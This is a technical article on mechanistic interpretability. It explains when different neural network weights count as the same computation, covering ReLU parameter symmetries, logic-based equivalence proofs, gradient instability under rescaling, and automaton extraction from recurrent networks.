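# Describing neural networks symbolically: when different weights count as the same computation, and when the description is too simple

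## What it means for two networks to do the same thing

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers that determine what each step does, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs on a set of examples are good enough. Nobody writes down the procedure that results, and it is hard to read off the weights even in small networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it in a form people can follow, such as a formula, a short program, a diagram of causes, or an automaton (a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them). A symbolic description like this usually fits many configurations of weights, and anyone who offers one is claiming, openly or not, that all of those configurations do the same thing. Researchers define "the same" in several ways, which give different answers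 even for very simple networks.

### One network, worked by hand

Consider a network that takes two non-negative numbers, a and b. Between input and output sits a single hidden layer, a layer being a set of units that work side by side. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights and adds up the products. It passes the total on if the total is positive, and passes on zero otherwise, an operation that researchers call ReLU (for rectified linear unit). The first hidden unit has weights 1 and −1, the second has −1 and 1, and the output adds the two results with weights 1 and 1:

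- h₁ = ReLU(a − b)
- h₂ = ReLU(b − a)
- output = h₁ + h₂

The values h₁ and h₂ are activations, which depend on the input, while the six weights are fixed. The activations are 3 and 0 when a = 5 and b = 2, and 0 and 3 when a = 2 and b = 5. The output is 3 in both cases. The network computes |a − b|, the distance between the two numbers.

Dividing neural networks into groups requires an equivalence relation. This is a rule under which everything matches itself, B matches A whenever A matches B, and A matches C whenever A matches B and B matches C (transitivity). Such a rule divides a collection into equivalence classes that do not overlap. Fractions are a familiar example, which Yanofsky (2010) uses in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*. The pairs (3, 5) and (6, 10) are different pairs of integers but represent the same rational number, because 3 × 10 = 5 × 6. The rational number is the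 class of all pairs that match in this way.

Yanofsky likewise proposes to define an algorithm as the class of all programs that are "essentially" the same. If two students each implement mergesort, they have written two programs but one algorithm. Quicksort is a different algorithm, but it computes the same function as mergesort because it puts the same lists into the same order. Grouping programs by function is therefore coarser than grouping them by algorithm. The strictest rule for "essentially the same" makes every program its own algorithm, the loosest makes all programs that compute the same function one algorithm, and other rules lie in between. Yanofsky concedes that the choice of rule is subjective.

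### Three rules for sameness

Under functional equivalence, two weight configurations count as the same if they give the same output on every possible input. Swapping the two hidden units above, together with their weights, changes the configuration but not the function. Such a change is called a parameter symmetry. In this example, a line of algebra shows that the outputs always match. Nobody can run a large network on every input, and Yanofsky points out that for programs in general, whether two of them compute the same function is undecidable.

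In practice, people compare two networks' outputs on a finite test set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines behavioural interpretability as the study of a model through input–output pairs from such a set, with the model treated as a black box. Two networks can match on the test set and still differ on other inputs. For example, if we delete the original network's second hidden unit, the output is just ReLU(a − b). The smaller network matches the original on any test set in which a is never smaller than b, however large the set is, but on the pair (2, 5) it gives 0 where the original gives 3.

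People also tend to loosen the test to something like "agrees on at least 99% of inputs", but this rule is not an equivalence relation, so it doesn't divide networks into separate classes. If network A differs from B on 10 inputs out of 1,000, and B differs from C on another 10, A and C may agree on only 98% and fail the test.

To call two networks the same algorithm, one has to look inside them. On this rule they are the same if one symbolic description fits the internal workings of both under a stated alignment map, which is the rule that translates activations into the description's variables. Take the description "find how much a exceeds b, find how much b exceeds a, add the two". In the original network h₁ is the first excess and h₂ is the second, so the map is trivial. Now build another network with three hidden units:

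- g₁ = ReLU(a − b)
- g₂ = ReLU(a)
- g₃ = ReLU(b)
- output = 2g₁ − g₂ + g₃

The pair (5, 2) gives 6 − 5 + 2 = 3 and the pair (2, 5) gives 0 − 2 + 5 = 3. For non-negative inputs this is |a − b| again, but the steps look different. The network finds the excess of a over b, doubles it and applies a correction, and no unit holds the excess of b over a. If the alignment map may only pair variables with single units, the two networks compute the same function by different algorithms. However, the weighted sum g₁ − g₂ + g₃ equals the excess of b over a on every input, and the output is g₁ plus that sum. If the map may read weighted sums, the description fits both networks, and they count as running the same algorithm. Whether two networks run the same algorithm therefore depends on which alignment maps are allowed, as well as on the networks themselves.

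Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define a network as an implementation of a description if some alignment map from a stated class makes the description fit, with an output error of at most η. Whether a network qualifies therefore depends on both the description and the class of maps. In their strictest case, the description is the network itself and only one map is available, so exactly one weight configuration implements it. In their loosest case, the description specifies only that an input produces an output and every map is available, so any network with the right outputs implements it, and the description carries no information about the steps in between.

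The tolerance η also allows networks that use the same algorithm to give different outputs. If the original network's output weights change from 1 and 1 to 1.01 and 0.98, the steps stay the same, but (5, 2) now gives 3.03 and (2, 5) gives 2.94, so the original and changed networks are not functionally equivalent. In Sun and Toneva's experiments, 600 networks check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. All of them are at least 96% accurate, though some sort the list and others count. Where accuracy is below 100%, even two networks that both sort can disagree about a particular list.

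All of this applies beyond toy cases. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) points out that training constrains how a network maps inputs to outputs but generally not how it computes that mapping. Similarly, Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a model of a natural phenomenon can track outcomes perfectly without sharing any of the phenomenon's structure. The same reasoning applies when comparing two networks.

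### Is there a fact about "the same algorithm"?

*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise equivalence relation captures what it means for two algorithms to be the same. One of its examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, which can use either division or repeated subtraction. Given 21 and 6, the division version finds the remainder 3 and stops because 3 divides 6. The subtraction version takes 6 away from 21 three times and then takes 3 away from 6. Most mathematicians call both of them Euclid's algorithm. But the subtraction version is slower, and a child who has not yet learned division can carry it out, so whether the two versions count as the same algorithm depends on the purpose.

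Fixing the purpose removes only part of the difficulty. Quicksort splits a list around a chosen element, the pivot, and a common variant uses the median of three elements as the pivot. Using five elements instead of three hardly makes a new algorithm, and neither does using seven instead of five. But if we keep adding elements until we are taking the median of the entire list, finding the pivot becomes practically as hard as the sorting it was supposed to help with. Each small step seems to preserve sameness, yet the first and last versions plainly differ, so sameness is not transitive.

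This is a strong argument against an all-purpose rule. It is a much weaker argument against a rule tied to a named description, a class of alignment maps and a tolerance, because such a rule gives a definite answer even where another person would have drawn the line elsewhere. A network can fit several descriptions, so sharing a description is not transitive either. The first and second networks may share one description and the second and third another, while the first and third share none. Sun and Toneva avoid this problem by comparing the whole sets of networks that implement each description, and treat two descriptions as equivalent when those sets are the same.

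### What an abstraction discards

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation of a network as an abstraction with two parts, an algorithm and a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's. The explanation simplifies the network by keeping only a circuit, the part held responsible for the behaviour, and by replacing continuous activations with a few discrete values. Méloux and colleagues also want the mapping to be consistent, meaning that running the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm.

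The |a − b| network has an abstraction of this sort with two true-or-false variables. "a exceeds b" is true when h₁ is positive, "b exceeds a" is true when h₂ is positive, and the description's output is "different" if either is true. For (5, 2), the activations 3 and 0 translate to true and false, which gives "different". The network's output of 3 also translates to "different" because it is positive. The description is right on every input, but it omits all magnitudes, so it does not distinguish (5, 2) from (500, 2).

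Abstractions form a hierarchy. The three-unit network makes the levels easier to see than the original does, because a group of its units performs a function that no single unit performs.

| Level | Contents in the three-unit network | Discarded since the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nine numbers | Nothing |
| Units | Three activations for each input | The particular weights behind them |
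| Groups of units | Two quantities, g₁ and g₁ − g₂ + g₃ | How each quantity is spread over the units |
| Variables | "a exceeds b", "b exceeds a" | The size of each excess |
| Algorithm | "Different if either is true" | Where in the network the variables sit |

Each more abstract level of description fits more weight configurations but answers fewer questions. The network's architecture does not determine where these levels lie. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) warns that the boundaries between layers may not coincide with intelligible units of computation. Using fewer variables also makes each variable more complex. A description with one variable per neuron has trivial operations but is as long as the network. Reducing it to a single variable makes it short, but that variable then has to contain everything the network does.

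### Faithfulness, and how to measure it

Interpretability researchers call a description faithful when it matches the network, but they use the word in two senses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes them. Behavioural faithfulness means that the description and the network produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness means that, over a stated distribution of data, the intermediate values the description gives for each layer closely match the network's activations there.

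The description "subtract b from a, then drop the sign" matches the original network's output on every input. Its intermediate value, a − b, can also be read from the network's activations, since it always equals h₁ − h₂. But the network's output depends on the sum h₁ + h₂. If the activations are changed from 3 and 0 to 2 and 1, the difference falls from 3 to 1, so the description predicts an output of 1, but the network still outputs 3. A value that is readable from the activations may play no part in producing the output. Causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops as a foundation for the field, therefore requires interventions on the description and the network to have matching effects, and interchange intervention accuracy measures how often they match.

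Whether a description of a network is faithful depends on what it claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues more generally that faithfulness is a form of accuracy and so can only be assessed against a definite claim.

For outputs the basic measure is simple. Méloux and colleagues define the error of a circuit as one minus the share of test inputs on which circuit and model give the same output:

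error = 1 − (number of inputs with equal outputs) ÷ (number of inputs)

The same formula works for any description that predicts outputs, but we have to decide how close two outputs must be to count as equal. Against the network with output weights 1.01 and 0.98, the description |a − b| scores zero on every pair of unequal numbers if the outputs must match exactly. If they only have to match after rounding to the nearest whole number, it scores 100% on whole numbers up to 10. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that every interpretation of a network uses some scale of precision and some metric, and that both depend on what the interpreter wants to do with the result.

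The choice of inputs matters at least as much, because measured agreement depends on the mix of test inputs as much as on the description. Suppose someone describes the original network as "the amount by which a exceeds b, or zero" and tests this on 1,000 pairs. The description is right for the 990 pairs in which a is at least as large as b and wrong for the 10 in which b is larger, so overall agreement is 99%. A larger test set with the same mix would give the same figure with more confidence. On data in which b is larger half the time, agreement would drop to 50%. In general, agreement is one minus the share of pairs in which b is larger.

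An average doesn't show which inputs an explanation gets wrong, so Barez and colleagues recommend separately analyzing the inputs it covers badly. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists as an open problem that evaluations often overestimate the reliability of interpretability methods. In every case, we need to ask which networks the description groups together, what it discards about them, and which inputs it has been tested on.

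## ReLU networks: different weights, identical function

Two of the networks in the previous section compute |a − b| with different weights. Researchers have worked out much of the general case for ReLU networks. They know which weight changes never alter the function, and under what conditions those changes account for every pair of equivalent networks. They can also derive the remaining equivalences by rewriting logical formulas.

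A full ReLU unit has one part that the earlier examples left out. Before it cuts off negative values, it adds a constant, the bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs. With a single input x, incoming weight w, bias b and outgoing weight v, the unit contributes

v · max(0, wx + b)

to the next layer. Training sets the biases as well, so a weight configuration includes them.

### Reordering and rescaling

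Swapping two hidden units, as in the previous section, is the simplest case of reordering. Any number of units in a layer can be reordered without changing the function, as long as each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights move with it, because the next layer only adds up their weighted outputs. A layer of d units has d! orders, so three units have six, and the counts for different layers multiply. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) gives the count for a single layer of 128 units as about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵.

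The other standard symmetry is positive rescaling. Multiplying a number by a positive constant c does not change its sign, so max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z). We can multiply a unit's incoming weight and bias by c and divide its outgoing weight by c:

v · max(0, wx + b) = (v/c) · max(0, cwx + cb)

In the unit 2 · max(0, 3x − 1), multiplying the incoming weight and bias by c = 1/3 changes the weight from 3 to 1 and the bias from −1 to −1/3. Dividing the outgoing weight by c raises it from 2 to 6, which gives 6 · max(0, x − 1/3). Both versions output 4 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0. The constant c must be positive, because a negative one would turn the unit on exactly where it used to be off.

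Reordering units works for any activation function that the whole layer shares, but rescaling depends on the shape of ReLU. Networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, allow only a sign flip instead, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). Deng and colleagues point out that an activation with both a floor and a ceiling also lacks the rescaling symmetry, because rescaling changes the level at which the unit saturates. In a residual network, each block adds its input to its output, so the two must share one scale and only the units inside a block can be rescaled independently.

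### Orbits and the quotient

The orbit of a weight configuration is the set of configurations reachable from it by a chosen family of symmetries, here reordering and positive rescaling of hidden units. A network with one input, three hidden units and one output has ten parameters: three incoming weights, three hidden biases, three outgoing weights and an output bias. Each hidden unit can be rescaled independently. If no two units are rescaled copies of each other, the orbit consists of six separate three-dimensional sheets in the ten-dimensional weight space, one for each ordering of the hidden units.

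The quotient is the space we get by treating each orbit as a single point. In this example it has 10 − 3 = 7 dimensions. To work with the quotient, one can pick a standard representative from each orbit. For a single input, we can rescale every unit until its incoming weight is 1 or −1, and then list the units in a fixed order. Consider two networks:

- 2 · max(0, 3x − 1) + 5 · max(0, −2x + 1)
- 20 · max(0, −x/2 + 1/4) + 3 · max(0, 2x − 2/3)

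The two networks differ in every parameter, but both reduce to 6 · max(0, x − 1/3) + 10 · max(0, −x + 1/2), so they lie on the same orbit. Some methods for extracting a program from a network first remove symmetries in this way.

Deng and colleagues use the quotient to measure how many different functions an architecture can compute. They bound the weights and count the functions needed for every function of the architecture to lie within a distance ε of one of them. If the count ignores symmetries, it grows like ε^(−S) as ε shrinks, where S is the number of weights. Accounting for rescaling lowers the exponent to S − H, where H is the number of units with a free scale, and accounting for reordering divides the count by the number of possible orderings. Deng and colleagues prove that the exponent cannot be lowered further.

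The share of dimensions this removes depends on the width. With one input and a single layer of 128 hidden units, S is 385 and H is 128, so it removes about a third of the dimensions. In a deep network with 1,000 units in every layer, it removes only about 0.1%. The quotient of a wide network therefore has almost as many dimensions as the original space, even though each of its points represents a huge number of reorderings of the units.

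### When reordering and rescaling are enough

Every configuration on an orbit computes the same function, but two configurations that compute the same function need not lie on the same orbit. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey, call the set of all configurations that compute a given function its fiber. This is the equivalence class under functional equivalence. A family of symmetries is complete if every fiber is a single orbit. For ReLU networks, reordering and rescaling fall short of this whenever some units do no work or share it, as in these examples with inputs between 0 and 1:

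| Units | Example | A further change that preserves the function |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 5 · max(0, x − 2) | Replace 5 by any number |
| Duplicate | 2 · max(0, 3x − 1) + 3 · max(0, 3x − 1) | Replace 2 and 3 by any numbers that add up to 5 |
| Cancelling | 4 · max(0, 3x − 1) − 4 · max(0, 3x − 1) | Give both units any other incoming weight and bias, the same for both |
| Always on | max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x + 2) | Replace the biases by any positive numbers that add up to 3 |

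Even a single unit max(0, wx + b) can compute the same function with parameters that rescaling can't convert into each other. Zhao and colleagues give the example of w = 0 with b = 0 or b = −1. The unit outputs zero everywhere in both cases, but rescaling can't turn a bias of 0 into −1.

Whether a unit is dead or always on depends on the allowed inputs. The unit max(0, x − 2) is dead for inputs up to 1 but active at 3. The three-unit network for |a − b| in the previous section contains the units max(0, a) and max(0, b). When a and b are non-negative, these units output a and b unchanged, which is why the network could match one with only two hidden units. On the pair (−1, −2), the two-unit network still gives the correct distance, 1, but the three-unit network gives 2. So a claim of functional equivalence always has to include the set of inputs it covers.

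Depth brings in equivalences of another kind. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Both networks output x when x is between 0 and 1, 0 when it is lower, and 1 when it is higher. The network on the left has two hidden layers and the one on the right has one. Changing only a single hidden layer and the weights around it can't turn one network into the other, because such a change keeps the number of layers the same.

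Zhao and colleagues cite a proof by Petzka and colleagues that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries of networks with one hidden layer if no two units switch on and off along the same boundary. Deng and colleagues show that the function determines almost every non-degenerate network with one hidden layer up to these two symmetries. They call a network non-degenerate if small changes to its weights can change the function in S − H independent directions, the most that rescaling permits.

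Less is known about deeper networks. According to Zhao and colleagues, if the layers never get wider from input to output, or if every layer is wider than the input, a set of configurations with positive volume has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, though that set may be a small part of the whole. In experiments, Grigsby and colleagues found that a network is more likely to have no further symmetries if its input and layers are wide, and less likely if it is deep. It is not known whether the function determines almost every non-degenerate deep network up to reordering and rescaling.

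Deng and colleagues also prove a completeness theorem that holds at any depth, but it covers only rules that turn every weight configuration of an architecture into one with the same function. The theorem assumes that every hidden layer has at least two units, that the inputs fill at least a small ball, and that the rule is quasianalytic (so smooth that its behaviour near one point fixes it everywhere). Under these conditions, the rule must be a fixed reordering followed by positive rescaling. This does not rule out the coincidences in the table. Shifting outgoing weight from one unit to its duplicate preserves the function only where there are duplicates, and no quasianalytic rule extends that shift to all configurations. The theorem therefore describes the symmetries of an architecture, and a particular trained network can still have more equivalents than its orbit contains.

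### Networks as formulas of many-valued logic

Zhang and Bölcskei cover the deep equivalences as well, by a method they model on Claude Shannon's analysis of switching circuits. Shannon wrote each circuit as a formula of Boolean logic, in which statements are either true (1) or false (0). Two circuits behave identically exactly when the laws of Boolean algebra turn one formula into the other. The values in a ReLU network vary continuously, so Zhang and Bölcskei use Łukasiewicz logic, where a truth value can be any number from 0 to 1. It has three operations:

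- not: ¬x = 1 − x
- or: x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)
- and: x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

On the values 0 and 1, these are the ordinary Boolean operations. For x = 0.7 and y = 0.6, they give ¬x = 0.3, x ⊕ y = 1 and x ⊙ y = 0.3. The "and" operation (⊙) is a ReLU unit with incoming weights 1 and 1 and bias −1. The "or" operation (⊕) equals 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y), which also takes one ReLU unit.

*Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced an algorithm that turns a network into a formula in many-valued logic. When the weights are whole numbers, the algorithm has three steps. The first caps every hidden unit's output at 1. It replaces any unit whose output could exceed 1 with several capped units whose outputs add up to the original output.

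The second step writes each capped unit as a formula by lowering its weights one at a time. Let σ(t) stand for t limited to the range from 0 to 1. For the unit max(0, 2x − 1), the rule gives

σ(2x − 1) = (σ(x − 1) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(x)

For x between 0 and 1, σ(x − 1) is 0 and σ(x) is x, so the formula reduces to x ⊙ x. At x = 0.9, both the unit and the formula give 0.8. In the third step, the algorithm substitutes these formulas into one another, layer by layer, until only one formula, written in terms of the network's inputs, remains.

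The third step discards the architecture. Zhang and Bölcskei compare two networks that both compute max(0, 6x − 5) for x between 0 and 1, one with two units in its first hidden layer and the other with one. Both turn into six copies of x joined by ⊙, and the formulas differ only in their brackets. Zhang and Bölcskei therefore stop after the second step and keep a graph with the layers of the capped network and a formula at every node. From this graph they can rebuild the original network exactly, provided that it is non-degenerate. Their definition of non-degenerate differs from that of Deng and colleagues. It requires that every hidden unit is positive for some allowed input and zero for another, that no two units in a layer compute the same function of that layer's inputs, and that every unit has at least one nonzero outgoing weight.

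The axioms of the logic are equations between formulas, such as x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x and x ⊙ ¬x = 0. Replacing one side of an axiom with the other anywhere in a formula leaves the formula's value unchanged on every input. In a network, the first axiom corresponds to reordering units, and the second to removing a part that always outputs zero.

A small case, which Zhang and Bölcskei also use, shows the procedure at work. Take a network with inputs x and y and three units in its first layer: max(0, x + y − 1), max(0, y − x) and max(0, x − y). The last two are the hidden units of the |a − b| network. A unit in the second layer adds them and subtracts 1, and the output is the value of this unit plus that of the first. The formula is

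(x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y))

and the axioms simplify it as follows:

1. Reorder and regroup the terms joined by ⊙: (x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y))
2. Replace x ⊙ ¬x and y ⊙ ¬y by 0: (x ⊙ y) ⊕ (0 ⊙ 0)
3. Replace 0 ⊙ 0 by 0: (x ⊙ y) ⊕ 0
4. Drop the 0: x ⊙ y

When x and y are both between 0 and 1, a single unit, max(0, x + y − 1), can replace the entire network. Two numbers in that range are never more than 1 apart, so the second-layer unit is dead. The replacement is valid only on that range. At x = 3 and y = 0, the original network outputs 4 and the simplified one outputs 2.

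The main theorem applies to non-degenerate networks whose weights and biases are whole numbers, whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and whose single output also stays between 0 and 1. Two such networks compute the same function if and only if applying the axioms a finite number of times turns one network's formula into the other's. The difficult direction is showing that the axioms can derive every equivalence, which follows from a completeness theorem that C. C. Chang proved for the logic. Zhang and Bölcskei extend the result to fractional and then to arbitrary real weights by adding axioms for division and for multiplication by a number, which introduce positive rescaling. With real weights, they can also shift and stretch the range of inputs and outputs, so the theorem covers any bounded box of inputs.

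This theorem makes functional equivalence decidable for ReLU networks with whole-number weights, whereas it is undecidable for programs in general. Two such networks either have a finite derivation of their equivalence or differ at some point with rational coordinates, so a search that alternates between derivations and test points must end. The theorem gives no limit on how long the search takes.

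However, some intermediate steps in the derivation may not be networks. For example, the axiom (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x equates two ways of computing the larger of x and y. Applying it requires first merging two layers into a single node that computes this maximum, which no single capped unit can compute.

The formula reproduces the network's behaviour exactly on the inputs it covers, but it is much less useful as an explanation. Its variables are the network's raw inputs, and it need not be shorter or easier to follow than the weights, since lowering a weight by one can replace one expression with two. The worked examples have only a few units. The axioms also never connect networks that use the same algorithm to compute different functions, as can happen in modular addition.

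### Moving along an orbit to test gradients

Researchers often judge the parts of a network by numbers computed from its weights, but these numbers can differ between sets of weights that produce the same function. A common example is the gradient, which measures how fast the network's error changes as each weight changes. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights, and engineers also take a large gradient as a sign that a part of the network is important, for example when choosing which parts to delete (pruning).

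The two versions of the ReLU unit from earlier show the difficulty. The table gives the sensitivity of their output at x = 1, which is what the gradient of the error is built from:

| At x = 1 | 2 · max(0, 3x − 1) | 6 · max(0, x − 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | 4 |
| Sensitivity to the input x | 6 | 6 |
| Sensitivity to the incoming weight | 2 | 6 |
| Sensitivity to the outgoing weight | 2 | 2/3 |
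| Incoming weight × its sensitivity | 6 | 6 |
| Outgoing weight × its sensitivity | 4 | 4 |

Both versions compute the same function, but judged by sensitivity, the incoming weight matters as much as the outgoing weight in the first version and nine times as much in the second.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested how much this affects transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their layers contain attention heads, which compute how much information to pass from each word in a text to each other word. A head does this by multiplying a "query" by a "key", using separate weights to compute each. If we multiply the query weights by c and divide the key weights by c, the product stays the same. ReLU units allow the same kind of rescaling, and so does a second pair of weight matrices in each head.

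Kim rescales a trained model and checks that its outputs have not changed beyond rounding error. Kim then computes the gradients of both versions and compares the decisions an engineer would base on them. The models included text classifiers, an image classifier and three language models with up to 1.1 billion weights. The main experiment made 66 comparisons, each on a single attention layer of a text classifier, and rescaling changed none of the classifiers' predictions.

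Rescaling did change the raw gradients. In the median comparison, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was still in the top three after rescaling, and in some comparisons none was. The average gradient size grew by a factor of 1.98 to 3.52. Some training methods shrink an example's gradient if it exceeds a threshold. In the median comparison, rescaling changed whether the gradient would be shrunk for 20.8% of examples.

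These differences led to differences in accuracy after pruning. In 14 further comparisons, Kim rescaled all attention layers of a classifier and removed the 15% of heads with the smallest gradients. The largest gap was in a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It was right on 50.92% of reviews, close to chance, when pruned according to its original weights, and on 94.84% when pruned according to the rescaled weights. The two selections of 22 heads differed in only four heads, and no other pair among the 14 overlapped more. A small change in which heads are removed can therefore have a large effect, though milder rescaling on the same task produced gaps below one percentage point.

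Three other measurements picked the same top three heads in all 66 comparisons:

- removing a head and recording how the output changes (ablation)
- multiplying the size of each block of weights by the size of its gradient, as in the last two rows of the table
- bringing the paired weights to equal size before computing the gradient

Gradients with respect to the input also stay the same, because they depend only on the function. Kim adds that a stable measurement can still be a poor one, since pruning by the balanced gradients can damage a model.

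Kim also proves that when every head has nonzero gradients and its own free scale, one can produce any ranking of the heads by choosing the scales. In eight public models, the factors needed to balance the paired weights lay between 0.837 and 1.077, a milder imbalance than the experiments introduced. The experiments therefore don't show how often rankings from unmodified models are misleading. But some compression methods rescale paired weights before pruning, which can unintentionally make the rankings misleading.

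A measurement that depends only on the function gives the same value for any two weight configurations that compute the same function. Raw gradients can differ between such configurations, so they do not describe the function alone. In the terms used earlier, a measurement is well defined at a point of the quotient only if it is constant along the corresponding orbit.

Raw gradients can still describe the implementation correctly. If we take one small training step to raise the ReLU unit's output at x = 1, changing each weight and the bias by 0.01 times the output's gradient with respect to that parameter, the output rises from 4 to 4.12 in the first version and to 4.73 in the second. The two versions respond differently to training, as expected from their gradients. Kim found the same in attention layers, where, after rescaling, an identical training step implied a change 10 to 23 times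 as large in the product of the paired weights.

A measurement can pass the rescaling test and still not be a property of the function. The duplicate units in the earlier table compute the same function whether their outgoing weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Deleting the first unit lowers the output by 2 · max(0, 3x − 1) in the first case and by 1 · max(0, 3x − 1) in the second. Rescaling does not change the effect of ablation, but that effect still depends on how a particular network divides the computation among its parts.

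## Recurrent networks and classifiers converted into automata, programs and equations

The formulas in the previous section reproduce a ReLU network exactly, but they can be as long as the weights they replace. Some networks have much shorter descriptions. In the early 1990s, researchers began converting recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, into automata, and later into programs. For classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, a 2024 method searches for a single equation. These descriptions are short because each leaves out part of what the network does.

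### Grouping continuous states

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers, by a fixed rule after each symbol. It accepts or rejects the sequence depending on the final state. A finite automaton works the same way but has a finite number of states, and a table gives the next state for each state and symbol. It accepts a sequence if the final state is one of those marked as accepting. The set of sequences that an automaton accepts is its language.

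A simple example is parity, the task of accepting a string of 0s and 1s if it contains an odd number of 1s. An automaton for this needs two states, "even" and "odd", and accepts in "odd". Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged.

The |a − b| network from the first section can do the same task if we feed its output back in as one of its inputs. The distance between two binary digits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so a state h that starts at 0 and changes to |h − x| after each symbol x keeps track of parity. Training rarely produces such exact weights, so suppose the output weights are slightly off:

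new h = 1.01 · max(0, h − x) + 0.98 · max(0, x − h)

The network accepts if h ends above 0.5.

| String | Final h | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | Accept |
| 10 | 0.990 | Accept |
| 11 | 0.020 | Reject |
| 111 | 0.961 | Accept |
| 1111 | 0.038 | Reject |

For every string of up to ten digits, h stays within 0.1 of either 0 or 1. We can therefore label states near 0 "even" and states near 1 "odd". This labeling is an alignment map, and under it the parity automaton describes the network correctly at each step. On longer strings, the two groups of states can move closer together. After 227 ones in a row, h is just under 0.5, and the network rejects a string that the automaton accepts.

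Now take a second network whose state holds two numbers, the parity so far and the latest symbol. Its states form four groups:

| State | Verdict | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, latest 0 | Reject | Even, latest 0 | Odd, latest 1 |
| Even, latest 1 | Reject | Even, latest 0 | Odd, latest 1 |
| Odd, latest 0 | Accept | Odd, latest 0 | Even, latest 1 |
| Odd, latest 1 | Accept | Odd, latest 0 | Even, latest 1 |

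A standard procedure reduces any automaton to the smallest one that accepts the same strings. It first sorts the states into an accepting set and a rejecting set. If a symbol takes two states in the same set to different sets, the procedure separates them, and it continues until no such pair remains. In the example, the first sorting needs no further splits, because a 0 takes every state to a state in the same set and a 1 takes every state to a state in the other set. The two sets become the two states of the parity automaton.

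The smallest automaton for a given set of strings is unique apart from the names of its states, so two automata accept the same strings exactly when their minimised forms match. This gives a standard form for comparing networks with different weights or numbers of units. However, minimisation removes the record of the latest symbol, which the second network does store. The comparison shows whether two networks compute the same function, but it doesn't show whether they use the same algorithm.

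### Dividing the state space into cells

To automate the grouping, Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the state space into cells. Their networks had a handful of state units with values between 0 and 1, and one of these units gave the verdict. When they plotted the states of a network trained to reject strings with three 0s in a row, the points formed clusters. They took the clusters to correspond to the states of an automaton, and extracted it in four steps:

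1. Divide the range of each unit into q equal intervals. With N units this gives q^N cells, or 6,561 for eight units and q = 3.
2. Start in the cell that contains the network's initial state, and feed in each possible symbol.
3. If a symbol leads to a new cell, add a state to the automaton. If it leads to a cell already visited, add only the transition. Continue from each new cell until no more appear.
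4. Minimise the result.

For the parity network with q = 2, one cell contains the values of h below 0.5 and the other contains those above. The search visits both cells, records four transitions and stops. It continues from each cell only once, from the first state that reached it, so it never follows the slow drift within a cell.

The extracted automaton depends on q. Omlin and Giles extracted three different minimised automata from one network, using q = 3, 6 and 8, and all three classified every training string correctly. They recommended the smallest automaton consistent with the training strings, which in their experiments always came from the smallest q that produced a consistent automaton.

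They tested this advice on the language of a randomly generated ten-state automaton. They trained 25 networks with eight state units on 1,000 strings, and then counted how often the networks and the extracted automata misclassified other strings:

| Test strings | Networks | Smallest consistent automata | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| All up to length 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
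| 1,000 of length 100 | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 of length 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

The smallest automata were far more accurate than the networks they came from. Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors to internal states that become unstable as strings get longer, as in the parity example. With 300 training strings instead of 1,000, the error rates on the longest strings rose to 25.89% for the networks and 12.39% for the smallest automata.

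This result is good for recovering the language but less good for describing the network. If a network is wrong on 4.59% of strings and its automaton on only 0.02%, the two must disagree on at least 4.57%. Choosing the smallest automaton that fits the training strings favours the rule behind the data and leaves out the network's mistakes. The other automata had error rates closer to the networks', but even equal rates wouldn't show that they made the same errors.

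### Queries and counterexamples

The number of such cells becomes unmanageable in larger networks. With 50 state units, even two intervals per unit give 2⁵⁰ cells. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried the method on networks with 50 to 500 units per layer. After 1,000 seconds it had not completed an automaton, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

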